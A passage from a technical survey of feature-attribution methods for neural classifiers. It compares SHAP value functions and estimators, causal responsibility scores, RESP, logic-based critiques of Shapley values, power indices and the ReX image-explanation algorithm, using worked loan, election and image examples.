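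Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional version. To compute them, they proposed two simplifying assumptions. The first is that the features are independent, which leads to the interventional version. The second is that the model is also linear, which allows a single baseline of mean values. Most software makes at least one of these assumptions. Kumar and colleagues compared the stated definitions of several methods with what the methods compute, and found that KernelSHAP, the best-known SHAP estimator, is defined with the conditional version but computes the interventional one. Readers therefore cannot tell from the name "SHAP" which of the three quantities a paper reports.

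The choice also affects how many times the model must be queried. The baseline version needs one query per coalition. The interventional version needs one for each example that supplies missing values, so a background set of 100 examples means 100 queries for each coalition. For the conditional version, *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (Yeh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) estimates that sampling takes 10 to 100 queries per coalition, even when a model of how the features depend on one another is already available.

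### Explaining a probability or a decision

The value function also depends on which output of the network we use. This is usually the class probability or the raw score behind it, but the formula works just as well if v is 1 when the top class is the original one and 0 when it isn't, as in the loan example.

Shapley values for a classifier's probability can be quite different from those for its decision. Suppose a photograph has two superpixels, an insect and a leaf. The probability of "ladybug" is 0.10 when both are masked, 0.60 with the insect alone, 0.33 with the leaf alone and 0.83 with both, and "ladybug" is the top class whenever its probability exceeds 0.5. If we explain the probability, the insect's Shapley value is 0.50 and the leaf's is 0.23, nearly a third of the total. If we explain the decision, the insect's value is 1 and the leaf's is 0, because the leaf never changes the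 top class. The values for the probability describe the network's confidence, which may be what a developer wants to know, but they could easily mislead someone who wants to know why the label was "ladybug".

A feature's Shapley value can also depend on whether the explained output is a probability or a raw score. In a network with two classes, raising the gap between their raw scores from 5 to 8 is a large change, but it raises the probability only from 0.993 to 0.9997. A feature responsible for that rise gets substantial credit on the raw-score scale but almost none on the probability scale. With more than two classes, a feature can also raise the probability of "ladybug" just by lowering the score of "leaf beetle".

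### What exact values cost

The classifier's outputs on all 2ⁿ coalitions determine the exact Shapley value of every feature, so computing the values for all features takes no more queries than computing the value for one. In *Verified SHAP*, Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) tested the standard program for this exact computation on small networks for tabular data, with 100 background examples. It handled 2²⁰ coalitions, about a million, but ran out of graphics memory on anything larger.

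Bertossi and colleagues proved that computing SHAP values is #P-hard even when the features are independent. Problems in #P involve counting the solutions to an NP problem, rather than deciding whether one exists. A Shapley value depends on how many coalitions of each size a feature affects, and computer scientists regard such counting as harder than finding one smallest set.

Exact Shapley scores can be computed efficiently for some simpler models. In a linear model with independent features, the score of feature *i* is wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]), its coefficient times its deviation from the mean. Efficient exact methods also exist for additive models, which sum functions of a few features each. TreeSHAP computes exact scores for ensembles of decision trees in time proportional to TLD², where T is the number of trees, L the number of leaves and D the depth. For neural networks, comparable results exist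 only for restricted architectures.

Boetius and colleagues developed VeriSHAP, an algorithm that can compute exact values for ordinary networks without trying every coalition. It takes a group of coalitions, such as all those that keep feature 3 and mask feature 7, and uses the network's layers to calculate upper and lower limits on the outputs they could produce. If the two limits are far apart, it splits the group and tries again. On a small convolutional network for handwritten digits, with the image divided into 64 superpixels and a baseline of 0, it found the exact values in 34 seconds, although there are 2⁶⁴ coalitions. It succeeded because the output was constant across many of them. The digits are white on black, so masking an empty part of the image with black changes nothing. A colour photograph would probably be much harder. On tabular data, the largest case it solved exactly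 had 2²⁵ coalitions, and it failed to find even tight limits for three datasets with fewer than 60 features.

### Estimates from sampled coalitions

Permutation sampling follows the first formula. It draws a random ordering, restores the features in that order, records each change in the output, and averages over many orderings. With a fixed baseline, each ordering takes at most *n* + 1 queries and yields one contribution for every feature. The estimate is unbiased (right on average), and its typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of orderings. For the applicant's savings, whose true score is 1/6, the standard error after 100 orderings is about 0.04.

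*The Shapley Value in Database Management* (Bertossi, Livshits and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of guarantee for such estimates. An additive guarantee means that the estimate is within, say, 0.01 of the true value, and a multiplicative one means that it is within, say, 1 per cent of it. Sampling easily provides an additive guarantee when contributions are bounded, but its relative error can be large when the true score is tiny. The ranking of an image's least important superpixels may therefore be mostly noise.

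KernelSHAP turns the problem into a regression. It represents a coalition by its mask variables zᵢ (1 for a kept feature, 0 for a masked one) and fits the linear formula φ₀ + Σ φᵢzᵢ to the classifier's outputs by weighted least squares. The weight of a coalition of size *s* is

(n − 1) / [C(n, s) × s × (n − s)]

where C(*n*, *s*) is the number of coalitions of that size. With these weights, a regression on all the coalitions gives exactly the Shapley values, as Lundberg and Lee proved, in parallel with a result that economists had published in 1988. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full coalition, so the fitted formula has to match the classifier on those two, which ensures efficiency.

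The weights are largest for very small and very large coalitions. With 20 features, a coalition of one feature, or of 19, has 48,620 times the weight of a coalition of ten. These extreme coalitions show the effect of a feature almost alone, or of removing it from an almost complete input. Although there are far fewer coalitions of size 1 than of size 10, their total weight is about five times as large. For the loan applicant, the six coalitions of one or two features have equal weights, and the regression again gives 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

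In practice KernelSHAP queries only a sample of coalitions, and the user decides how many. Lundberg and Lee used 50,000 samples for their images of handwritten digits. In *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020), Covert and Lee found that the resulting error is almost entirely random variation between samples rather than bias. Their unbiased variant had much higher variance, so they recommend the original. Users can estimate the size of the error by repeating the run with new samples, but not from a single run.

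Most current estimators also use paired sampling, where each sampled coalition S comes with its complement, the features S leaves out. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why this helps. Any value function is the sum of an even part, which is the same for a coalition and its complement, and an odd part, which has opposite signs for the two. The even part doesn't affect Shapley values, because if adding feature *i* to S raises it by some amount, adding *i* to the complement of S ∪ {*i*} lowers it by the same amount, and the Shapley formula gives the two changes equal weight. Pairing lets the regression separate the two parts, so errors in fitting the even part don't affect the scores.

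Fumagalli and colleagues measured how accurate several estimators are on images. They took a vision transformer that classifies photographs and divided each photograph into a 4 by 4 grid, which gives 65,536 coalitions, few enough to compute the exact values for comparison. With a budget of 1,705 queries per photograph, the errors were:

| Estimator | Mean squared error | Square root of that error |
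|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 0.00012 | 0.011 |
| Unbiased KernelSHAP | 0.00012 | 0.011 |
| LeverageSHAP | 0.000035 | 0.006 |
| OddSHAP | 0.000013 | 0.004 |
| RegressionMSR | 0.000010 | 0.003 |

LeverageSHAP is a version of KernelSHAP that samples coalitions differently. OddSHAP, which Fumagalli and colleagues propose, and RegressionMSR both use decision trees to learn how features interact. If the explained output is a probability, 16 scores can average at most 1/16, or about 0.06, so an error of 0.011 is noticeable and one of 0.003 is small. The benchmark does not include the original KernelSHAP, but Boetius and colleagues found it less accurate than LeverageSHAP on tabular networks.

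Another method in this benchmark uses fewer queries by assuming that features never interact in groups of five or more. It did very well on most of the decision-tree models, but on the photographs its error was more than four times that of permutation sampling. Deep networks apparently respond to combinations that large, so an estimator's accuracy on trees does not reliably predict its accuracy on images.

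### Estimates from gradients

Sampling coalitions becomes impractical when every pixel is a feature. A 224 by 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels, so a single ordering takes about 50,000 queries. GradientSHAP and DeepLIFT SHAP score all the pixels at once, but they need access to the network's internals.

GradientSHAP uses the gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes as each input value changes. One backward pass through the network computes it for all the pixels. The method draws an example b from the data and a random number α between 0 and 1, and runs the network on the blend b + α(x − b), which looks like one photograph showing through another. It then averages over many draws:

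φᵢ = E[(xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ], with the gradient taken at the blend

Each draw takes one query and one backward pass, regardless of the number of features. More draws reduce the sampling error, but the average approaches the mean of Integrated Gradients, which can differ slightly from the Shapley value. Integrated Gradients is based on the Aumann–Shapley value, which extends Shapley's idea from players who are present or absent to quantities that grow continuously. The two methods agree for some functions, including the loan rule written as x1 + x2x3 − x1x2x3, but not in general.

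Shapley values and Integrated Gradients can differ even for a single neuron. Suppose a neuron computes max(0, x1 + x2 − 1), the input is (2, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0). The output is 2 for the full input, 1 with x1 alone, and 0 with x2 alone or with neither, so the Shapley values are 1.5 and 0.5. Integrated Gradients gives 1.33 and 0.67, because on the straight line from the baseline to the input, the neuron stays at 0 for the first third and then responds equally to both features.

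DeepLIFT SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced as Deep SHAP, runs the network once on the input and once on a baseline and records how much each neuron's value differs between the two. It then works backwards from the output, dividing each neuron's difference among the neurons that feed into it. With several baselines it averages the results, so it needs roughly two queries and one backward pass per baseline. Its error comes from treating each neuron as linear between its two recorded values. In the example above, the sum inside the neuron rises by 3 and the output by 2, so the method multiplies each feature's change by 2/3 and also gets 1.33 and 0.67. Sarpong and Commey say the method is exact for networks made of linear layers and neurons of this kind when there is one fixed baseline, but this example contradicts them. In a deep network such errors may add up or cancel, and adding baselines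 does not remove them.

Unlike the other estimators, DeepLIFT SHAP never runs the network on a masked, spliced or blended input. If its baselines are real examples, it runs the network only on ordinary data. However, the quantity it approximates is still an average over spliced inputs, and it uses a linear approximation of the network's response to them instead of the actual response.

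## Where the two scores disagree on the same classifier

For the loan applicant who has a guarantor, a job and savings, the definitions give three different profiles:

| Score | Guarantor | Job | Savings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual responsibility | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/2 |
| Sufficient responsibility | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Shapley value, baseline 0 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |

All three rows are exact and come from the same eight queries, so the differences are not estimation errors. Sufficient responsibility and the Shapley value both rank her guarantor first, but the guarantor's score is twice that of her job under sufficient responsibility and four times that of her job under the Shapley value.

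### The smallest set and the number of sets

Counterfactual responsibility produces a three-way tie because, as Baier and colleagues point out, it does not depend on how many minimal sets of changes a feature belongs to. A feature that belongs to many of them is arguably more influential, since it relies less on any particular other feature. According to Baier and colleagues, this reasoning led researchers in software verification to measure responsibility with Shapley values instead.

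For the loan applicant, the Shapley value does reflect that the guarantor belongs to two minimal sets of changes and the job to only one.

The gap widens as features are added. Suppose the bank replaces the job and savings requirement with nine documents, all required from anyone without a guarantor. An applicant has the guarantor and all nine documents. Counterfactual responsibility is 1/2 for all ten features, because she would be refused the loan if she lost the guarantor and any one document. Sufficient responsibility is 1 for the guarantor and 1/9 for each document. The Shapley values are 9/10 for the guarantor and 1/90 for each document. The score of 1/2 for each document is useful if she wants to know how close she is to being refused, but it greatly overstates how much a single document usually contributes.

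Elections show the effect of sharing out a fixed total. Take eleven voters and a simple majority, and let a masked vote count as a "no". With *y* yes votes, where *y* is at least 6, each yes vote has a counterfactual responsibility of 1/(*y* − 5) and a Shapley value of 1/*y*:

| Result | Counterfactual responsibility | Sufficient responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–0 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/11 |
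| 8–3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/8 |
| 6–5 | 1 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

At 6–5, all six winning voters can have responsibility 1, but their Shapley values must add up to 1. Between the 11–0 election and the 6–5 one, responsibility grows sixfold, while the Shapley value less than doubles, and only because fewer voters share the credit. In a 501–500 election, each winning voter could have reversed the result alone but has a Shapley value of 1/501. This is much less than the 1/11 of a voter in the 11–0 election, who could not have changed the result alone. A small Shapley value therefore doesn't show that the decision would stay the same without the feature.

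### Where the decision threshold lies

The Shapley values compared so far explain a decision, but Shapley values for a network usually explain a probability. Suppose a network has two features and gives the original class a probability of 0.1 when both are masked, 0.9 with only feature A kept, 0.3 with only feature B kept, and 0.95 with both kept. The network chooses that class if its probability exceeds 0.5.

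B's Shapley value is ½ × [(0.3 − 0.1) + (0.95 − 0.9)] = 0.125, and A's is 0.725. Both kinds of responsibility are 0 for B, because the class depends only on A across the four queries. B only raises the classifier's confidence, like the leaf in the ladybug photograph.

The threshold matters more than this one case suggests. If we keep the four probabilities and move it, B's Shapley value stays at 0.125, but its responsibility can take almost any value:

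| Threshold | What the decision requires | B's counterfactual responsibility | B's sufficient responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | A or B | 1/2 | 1 |
| 0.50 | A | 0 | 0 |
| 0.92 | A and B | 1 | 1/2 |

A bank that approves only very safe applicants might well use a threshold like 0.92. In a network with many classes, the threshold is the runner-up's probability, which changes from query to query. Responsibility can therefore differ sharply between two nearly identical photographs if a query on one of them falls just short of the boundary. Shapley values for the probability change more smoothly, but they don't show where the boundary is.

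### Features that count against the outcome

Responsibility lies between 0 and 1 by definition, so it cannot show that a feature worked against the decision. The bank in the earlier example approves anyone with a guarantor, unless the applicant has a recent default and no letter explaining it. An applicant with a guarantor, a default and a letter gets the loan. With 0 as the baseline, her Shapley values are 5/6 for the guarantor, 1/3 for the letter and −1/6 for the default. The default's value is negative because adding it to the guarantor without the letter turns an approval into a refusal. Both kinds of responsibility give the default 0, the same score they give a feature the classifier ignores.

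Bertossi and colleagues take the negative scores they observed as a sign that SHAP lacks a causal meaning. That seems too harsh, because the default does count against her and an auditor may want to know it. But a negative score is hard to read as a share of anything.

Negative values can also depend on the baseline. In the 6–5 election, the five "no" votes have Shapley values of 0 if a masked vote counts as a "no", because masking doesn't change them. If masking reverses a vote, each "no" vote gets about −0.24 and each "yes" vote about 0.37, more than twice the earlier 1/6. Counterfactual responsibility is 1 for the "yes" votes and 0 for the "no" votes under either baseline.

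### RESP, and how far it meets SHAP

The responsibility formula allows for only one way to change a feature. But an age can change to dozens of other ages, only some of which alter the decision. Bertossi and colleagues addressed this with a score called RESP.

They illustrate the problem with a customer, Alice, whom a bank refuses a loan. Among millions of earlier customers, the clerk finds one who matched her in everything except a birthplace in Luxembourg, and who got the loan. Changing Alice's birthplace is thus enough to reverse the decision, and plain responsibility would be 1. It is a poor explanation all the same, because nearly every other birthplace would have left her without a loan. Bertossi and colleagues therefore average over the alternative values, weighting each by how common it is:

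COUNTER(F) = L(e\*) − E[L(e) given that e agrees with e\* on every feature except F]

L is the decision, where 1 is the outcome to be explained, and e\* is the customer. The result for Alice's birthplace is close to 0.

If COUNTER is exactly 0, RESP allows changes to some other features Γ first, which play the part of the witness:

RESP(F) = (L(e′) − E[L(e″)]) / (1 + |Γ|)

Here e′ is the customer after the changes to Γ, which must not alter the decision, and e″ is e′ with F varied as well. Γ must be as small as possible while giving a nonzero score, and its new values are the ones that maximize the score.

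Suppose half of all customers have a guarantor, half have a job and half have savings, all independently. No single change undoes our applicant's approval, so COUNTER is 0 for each of her features. If we take away her job, the decision depends on the guarantor, which half of the population lacks, so the guarantor's RESP is (1 − 1/2)/2 = 1/4. Her job and savings also have a RESP of 1/4. If 90 per cent of customers had a guarantor, its RESP would fall to 0.05. For two-valued features, RESP is counterfactual responsibility multiplied by the proportion of people who have the other value, so it combines how much the decision depends on a feature with how unusual a different value would be.

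COUNTER is the average effect that Bertossi and colleagues found inside the Shapley value. They split a feature's SHAP score into *n* levels according to how many other features are in the coalition it joins, from 0 to *n* − 1, and show that

SHAP(F, level *n* − 1) = COUNTER(F) / *n*

The equation covers only the top level, where F joins all the other features. In addition, RESP equals COUNTER only when Γ is empty. Bertossi and colleagues therefore see their result as evidence of how different the scores are.

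The link covers more of the scores in some cases than in others. Under the rule "job AND savings", with the same half-and-half population, an applicant with both has a COUNTER of 1/2 for each feature. Each feature's SHAP score is 3/8, most of which (1/4) comes from the top level. For the applicant with the guarantor, both sides of the proposition are 0. Her SHAP scores of 5/24, 1/12 and 1/12 come entirely from smaller coalitions, and her RESP scores of 1/4 entirely from non-empty contingency sets.

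The equation also requires both sides to use the same population model, which Bertossi and colleagues found hard to arrange. They computed SHAP from the recorded customers alone, and RESP by drawing each feature independently. The recorded customers are unsuitable for RESP because hardly any of them closely match another. For 30 features of ten values each and 10,000 records, their formula gives an upper limit of about 1 in 5,000 on the chance that a random customer has any explanation with eight or fewer contingent changes (the figure they print is ten times smaller, apparently because of an arithmetic error).

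### Irrelevant features with large Shapley values

The applicant's recent default had a responsibility of 0 but a Shapley value of −1/6. Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva, who study explanations based on formal logic, consider this kind of result a defect in Shapley values. Their 2023 paper, *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, showed that Shapley values can give an irrelevant feature a nonzero score, rank it above a relevant one, or give a relevant feature a score of 0. Earlier critics had mostly complained about the estimates that software produces, but these failures remain even when the values are computed exactly.

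Huang and Marques-Silva call a feature relevant if it belongs to a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the class, whatever values the other features take. This is the strict kind of sufficiency that Chockler and colleagues rejected for images. A feature belongs to one of these guaranteeing sets exactly when it belongs to a minimal set of changes that alters the decision. For the loan applicant, the guaranteeing sets are {guarantor} and {job, savings}, and the sets of changes are {guarantor, job} and {guarantor, savings}. Each set of changes must include a feature from every guaranteeing set, and the same three features appear in both lists. A feature is therefore irrelevant exactly when its counterfactual responsibility is 0, provided we allow changes to any other value. So when Huang and Marques-Silva criticize Shapley values, they are comparing them with whether a feature's responsibility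 is above 0, not with how large it is.

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, work through a decision tree with four features, each 0 or 1. The tree outputs 1 when x1 is 0 and exactly one of x2, x3 and x4 is 1, and otherwise outputs 0. The input is (0,0,0,0), so the output is 0. Changing x2, x3 or x4 alone flips the output to 1. Changing x1 doesn't, and no minimal set of changes includes it, because x1 = 1 always gives 0. So x1 is irrelevant and the other three are relevant, each with a responsibility of 1. If absent features take every combination of values with equal probability, the Shapley values are:

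| Feature | Relevant | Counterfactual responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | no | 0 | 0.1719 |
| x2 | yes | 1 | −0.1198 |
| x3 | yes | 1 | −0.1198 |
| x4 | yes | 1 | −0.1198 |

The irrelevant feature, x1, has the largest Shapley value in absolute terms. The tree outputs 1 for 3 of the 16 possible inputs, and all three have x1 = 0, so fixing x1 at 0 doubles the average output from 3/16 to 3/8. Fixing x1 has a similar effect in most other coalitions. It makes no difference only when x2, x3 and x4 are all fixed at 0, and that coalition has a quarter of the total weight.

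A user could learn the direction of x1's effect from the sign of its score, which is positive because x1 = 0 pushed the output towards 1 and away from the actual result. Marques-Silva and Huang argue that x1 plays no role in setting the output to 0 or in changing it. This is right by their definition, but the score does describe something real. If x1 had been 1, no change to the other features could have flipped the output, whereas with x1 = 0 one change is enough. A user who sorts the features by absolute value will look first at x1, even though it did nothing to support the decision. Sorting them by support for the output 0 instead puts x1 at the bottom of the list, where it arguably belongs.

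A relevant feature can have a Shapley value of 0, in which case the sign is no help. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a two-feature regression model that outputs 1 whenever x1 = 1. If x1 = 0, it outputs 3/2 when x2 = 1 and −1/2 when x2 = 0. For the input (1,1), x1 alone guarantees the output, yet its Shapley value is 0 and that of x2 is 1/4. The value for x1 is 0 because two effects cancel: fixing x1 first raises the average output from 3/4 to 1, but fixing it after x2 lowers the average from 5/4 to 1. The Shapley value measures how far a feature moves the average output, averaged over the orders in which features are fixed, and this can be 0 even for a feature that guarantees the output.

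Their matching example for classification is weaker because it averages class numbers as if they were quantities. A tree assigns inputs to classes numbered 0, 1, 4 and 7, and chooses class 1 exactly when x1 = 1. For an input in class 1, the Shapley values are 0 for x1, 0.083 for x2 and −0.5 for x3. If we instead explain the probability of class 1, as people normally do with a network, the tree reduces to the function x1, and the values become 1/2, 0 and 0. The four-feature tree doesn't have this problem, since its output is 0 or 1.

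How often such failures occur is less clear than their existence. Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four two-valued features, on all 16 inputs:

| Failure | Cases, out of 1,048,544 function–input pairs | Functions with at least one case |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero score | 781,696 | 99.67% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 105,184 | 61.72% |
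| A relevant feature scores 0 | 43,008 | 11.90% |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest score of all | 1,664 | 1.90% |

The percentages in the last column look high partly because a function is counted if even one of its 16 inputs is bad. An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one in about a tenth of individual cases, and the extreme failure in the worked example is rare. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) extends the existence result to functions with any number of variables. But most Boolean functions are arbitrary tables of zeros and ones, and we can't tell from either result how common these failures are in trained networks.

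Létoffé and colleagues quote defenders of SHAP who acknowledge the criticisms but point to its "demonstrated effectiveness", its part in discoveries published in leading journals, and more than 34,000 citations of Lundberg and Lee's paper by May 2025. Létoffé and colleagues answer that popularity cannot establish rigour, and they want the main conclusions of studies that relied on SHAP reassessed. Citations are poor evidence, because a misleading score can be cited as often as a sound one, but the call for reassessment goes further than the examples can support. Létoffé and colleagues also address the objection that real models are continuous while the examples are discrete. They give a continuous model with the same fault, in which the feature that fixes the output scores 0 and the other scores 1/2.

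### The corrected SHAP scores

Marques-Silva and Huang concluded in 2023 that the idea of using Shapley values for explanation was "fundamentally flawed". In *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024), Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva narrowed their criticism to the value function and kept Shapley's formula. One value function they later used sets v(S) to 1 if fixing the features in S at their actual values guarantees the class, and to 0 otherwise. *The Explanation Game* (2025) traces this function to voting theory, where credit goes to the voters who are critical to a result.

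This change removes the failures above. In the four-feature tree, only coalitions that contain all of x2, x3 and x4 guarantee the output, so these features get 1/3 each and x1 gets 0. In the regression model, x1 gets 1 and x2 gets 0. For the applicant with the letter, the letter and the guarantor get 1/2 each and the default gets 0. Adding a feature to a coalition never removes a guarantee, so no score is negative, and a score is 0 exactly when the feature is irrelevant. The scores for the loan applicant with a job and savings stay at 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, because the all-zero baseline is already the worst case under that rule.

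The corrected scores ignore any influence that doesn't help guarantee the class. A feature that raises the probability of a class from 0.55 to 0.99 without affecting the decision gets 0, as does a feature that counted against the outcome. Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025) acknowledge part of this limitation in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*. They note that coalitions which fail to guarantee the class also carry information, and they propose two further scores that measure how effectively each feature rules out inputs with a different class.

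A guarantee over every possible input is also hard to check for a large network, so the group's software, nuSHAP, checks only a sample. It accepts a coalition as sufficient if all the sampled inputs that share the coalition's values have the original class, and then estimates the Shapley values by sampling orderings. This makes the check fast, but the guarantee covers only the sample, so a coalition can pass even if a counterexample exists outside it.

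In 2026 Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP with the standard SHAP software on ten tabular datasets and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, giving both programs the same samples. They measured how well the two rankings agreed on the top five features, on a scale where identical lists score about 0.97. The averages ranged from 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers to 0.00 on the digits, which a convolutional network classified. Their description of the result as "essentially no correlation" fits the digits and several of the larger tables, but not the iris data or the other small datasets, where averages of 0.5 to 0.8 were common. The comparison shows that the choice of value function matters a great deal in practice, but it can't show which ranking is better, because nuSHAP is itself the standard of comparison.

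### Power indices over minimal sets

Political scientists and game theorists have long disagreed about how to measure a voter's power, and many of their indices lie between responsibility and the Shapley value. A voting body is defined by its winning coalitions, so if we count a coalition of features as winning when it is sufficient for the class, any power index can score features. Létoffé and colleagues credit Biradar and colleagues with an earlier study of several indices for this purpose. *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* (2024) adds others, including the Shapley–Shubik index, which is the Shapley value of a voting game, and the Banzhaf and Johnston indices.

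The Deegan–Packel index is the closest of them to responsibility. It gives every minimal winning coalition equal weight and splits the credit for each equally among its members. A feature's score is therefore the average, over all minimal sufficient sets, of 1 divided by the size of the set, counting 0 for sets that do not contain the feature. Sufficient responsibility is the maximum of the same numbers. Replacing the maximum with an average makes the score depend on how many of the sets contain the feature, which answers Baier and colleagues' complaint, and makes the scores add up to 1, like Shapley values.

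For the loan applicant, whose minimal sufficient sets are {guarantor} and {job, savings}, the scores line up as follows:

| Score | Guarantor | Job | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient responsibility | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Deegan–Packel | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Shapley–Shubik | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Banzhaf | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Johnston | 3/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

The lower three rows also count winning coalitions that are not minimal, such as the guarantor with the job. The guarantor is critical in more of these than either of the other two features, so its lead grows. The Johnston index, which divides the credit for each coalition among its critical members, gives the guarantor the largest lead.

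An index that uses only the minimal sufficient sets can score one feature above another that counts for more in the classifier. Suppose a bank approves applicants who collect at least five points: a guarantor is worth three, a job two, and each of three documents one. For an applicant who has everything, the minimal sufficient sets are the guarantor with the job, the guarantor with any two documents, and the job with all three documents. The Deegan–Packel index gives the job 0.15 and each document 0.18, although the job is worth twice as many points, because each document appears in more of the sets. The Shapley values put them in the right order, with 0.20 for the job and 0.12 for each document, and so does sufficient responsibility, with 1/2 for the job and 1/3 for each document. Counterfactual responsibility gives every feature 1/2.

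*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) proposes PCI, a causal score that takes a middle ground between responsibility and Shapley values. PCI is a weighted average over many witnesses, so it can be estimated by sampling instead of searching for one witness. But a single revealing witness may have little effect on the average if it is among many uninformative ones, or the sampling may miss it.

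Urbaniak and colleagues' main example is a bank that checks credit scores only for men and rejects everyone else. When the bank refuses a woman with bad credit, they say, SHAP splits the blame roughly evenly between her gender and her credit, although the bank never looked at her credit. Responsibility in the two-layer model of a classifier also splits the blame evenly. Both features would have to change before she was approved, so each has a counterfactual responsibility of 1/2. Shapley values with a creditworthy man as the baseline are also 1/2 each. To single out her gender, the analyst has to hold fixed the fact that she did not fail a credit check. That requires a variable for the check inside the bank's procedure, which a black-box query does not reveal.

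## How responsibility is estimated for a deep image classifier

Exact responsibility is infeasible to compute for the pixels of a photograph, so ReX scores large superpixels first and subdivides only the ones that seem to matter. ReX's *Background information* lists two earlier versions of the tool. DeepCover (2020) ranked pixels with statistical fault localization, which programmers use to find the faulty line in a program. DC-Causal (2021) introduced the causal approach, in a paper on photographs where something hides part of the main object. Chockler and colleagues published the current algorithm in June 2026.

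### From four rectangles to a ranking of pixels

With its default settings, ReX works as follows:

1. Split the image at random into four rectangles.
2. Query the network on the coalitions of these rectangles, and note which ones pass, meaning that the top class is still the original one.
3. Give each rectangle a responsibility score based on the results.
4. Take the passing coalition with the smallest area, split its rectangles into four again, and repeat steps 2 and 3 on the pieces.
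5. Stop when a rectangle contains fewer than 10 pixels, or when all four have the same score.
6. Do all of this from 20 random starting partitions and combine the scores into one ranking of the pixels.
7. Mask the whole image and restore pixels in order of rank until the original class returns.

Chockler and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a bus that ResNet50 labels "bus" even though a person blocks the view of its middle. Four rectangles allow 15 coalitions with at least one rectangle visible. One of these is the complete photograph, which the network has already classified, so each round takes 14 queries: four with a single rectangle visible, six with two and four with three. The network labels only some of the altered photographs "bus".

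ReX fills masked rectangles with the value 0 by default. ReX's *Configuration* notes that the tool applies this value after normalization, the rescaling of pixel values that networks expect, so the colour it represents depends on the normalization. If normalization subtracts the average colour of the network's training images, 0 represents that average, a warm grey rather than black. The choice of masking value can change the result, as later evidence shows.

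If one rectangle passes alone, ReX can mask the other three and subdivide it. If the upper left and lower left rectangles pass together but neither passes alone, masking the lower one while dividing the upper one would make every query fail. ReX therefore keeps the lower rectangle at its original values while it divides the upper one, and then swaps their roles. A rectangle gains no further score while it is held fixed.

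As a side effect, each fragment is scored with the whole partner rectangle visible, so the network sees more of that rectangle than it will in the final explanation. Suppose the network needs to see 60 per cent of an object that lies half in each rectangle. With the lower half fully visible, a fifth of the upper half is enough, and with the upper half fully visible, a fifth of the lower half is enough. But those two fragments together show only 20 per cent of the object. The scores can therefore help locate useful fragments, but they can't establish that the best-scoring fragments are sufficient together, so step 7 has to test that separately.

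If the important region is in the exact centre of the picture, all four rectangles may be equally necessary and get the same score. The scores then don't show where to look, so ReX discards that partition and tries another. The rectangles also cut through objects arbitrarily, and averaging over many partitions is meant to reduce the effect of these cuts. For the bus, a single starting partition gives a crude map of scores. With more partitions, two peaks appear, one on each side of the person. After 100 partitions, the higher peak is around the rear tyre, and the other is still visible.

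ReX calculates each pixel's value by dividing a rectangle's score equally among its pixels and adding up the results over all partitions. This division has a large effect on the ranking. A rectangle of 8 pixels with a score of 1/2 contributes about 0.06 to each pixel, while a quarter of the image with a score of 1 contributes only 0.00008. Pixels therefore rank high mostly because the search kept narrowing in on them. The ranking serves as a stand-in for an estimate of 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal sufficient set that contains each pixel, but the pixel values themselves do not estimate that quantity.

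The last step comes from DeepCover. ReX restores pixels in ranked order, starting with the highest, and queries the network after each addition. The paper describes adding one pixel at a time, but the tool adds ten by default to save queries. ReX stops once the restored pixels are enough for the network to predict the original class again.

### What a run costs

Chockler and colleagues give the number of queries as O(2^s n N), where *s* is the number of superpixels in each partition (4), *n* is the number of pixels in the image, and *N* is the number of starting partitions (20 by default). The factor 2^s comes from querying every coalition of the four rectangles. The factor *n* comes from the worst case, in which the search continues until every pixel is its own rectangle. For a 224 by 224 image, 2^s × n × N is about 16 million, ignoring constant factors, which the O notation omits. The number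 of queries grows in proportion to the number of pixels instead of doubling with each one.

The proof of this bound seems to assume that ReX divides each rectangle only once. But in the printed algorithm, the search continues into every coalition with a nonzero score, and each rectangle belongs to 8 of the 15 coalitions. Following all of them could divide the same rectangle repeatedly and exceed the bound. The default settings avoid this by following only the smallest passing coalition. According to ReX's documentation, keeping all passing coalitions may slow the search significantly.

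Ordinary runs need far fewer queries than the worst case. The online tutorial for ReX explains ResNet50's classification of a ladybird using ten starting partitions. The run made 1,106 queries, which is exactly 79 rounds of 14, and 343 of them passed. It reached a depth of seven subdivisions, about as expected, since quartering 50,176 pixels seven times leaves about three. The explanation had 140 pixels, or 0.28 per cent of the image, so finding it by adding ten pixels at a time would have taken 14 more queries. Chockler and colleagues report that the map takes about 4 seconds per image on a server with a graphics card, or about 6 seconds including the explanation.

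### What is exact and what is approximate

Within one partition, ReX tests every coalition, so it has enough information to compute the four rectangles' scores exactly. The rest of the procedure is approximate because ReX drops most of the image after each round, the scores depend on where the random cuts fall, and ReX averages results from partitions with different boundaries.

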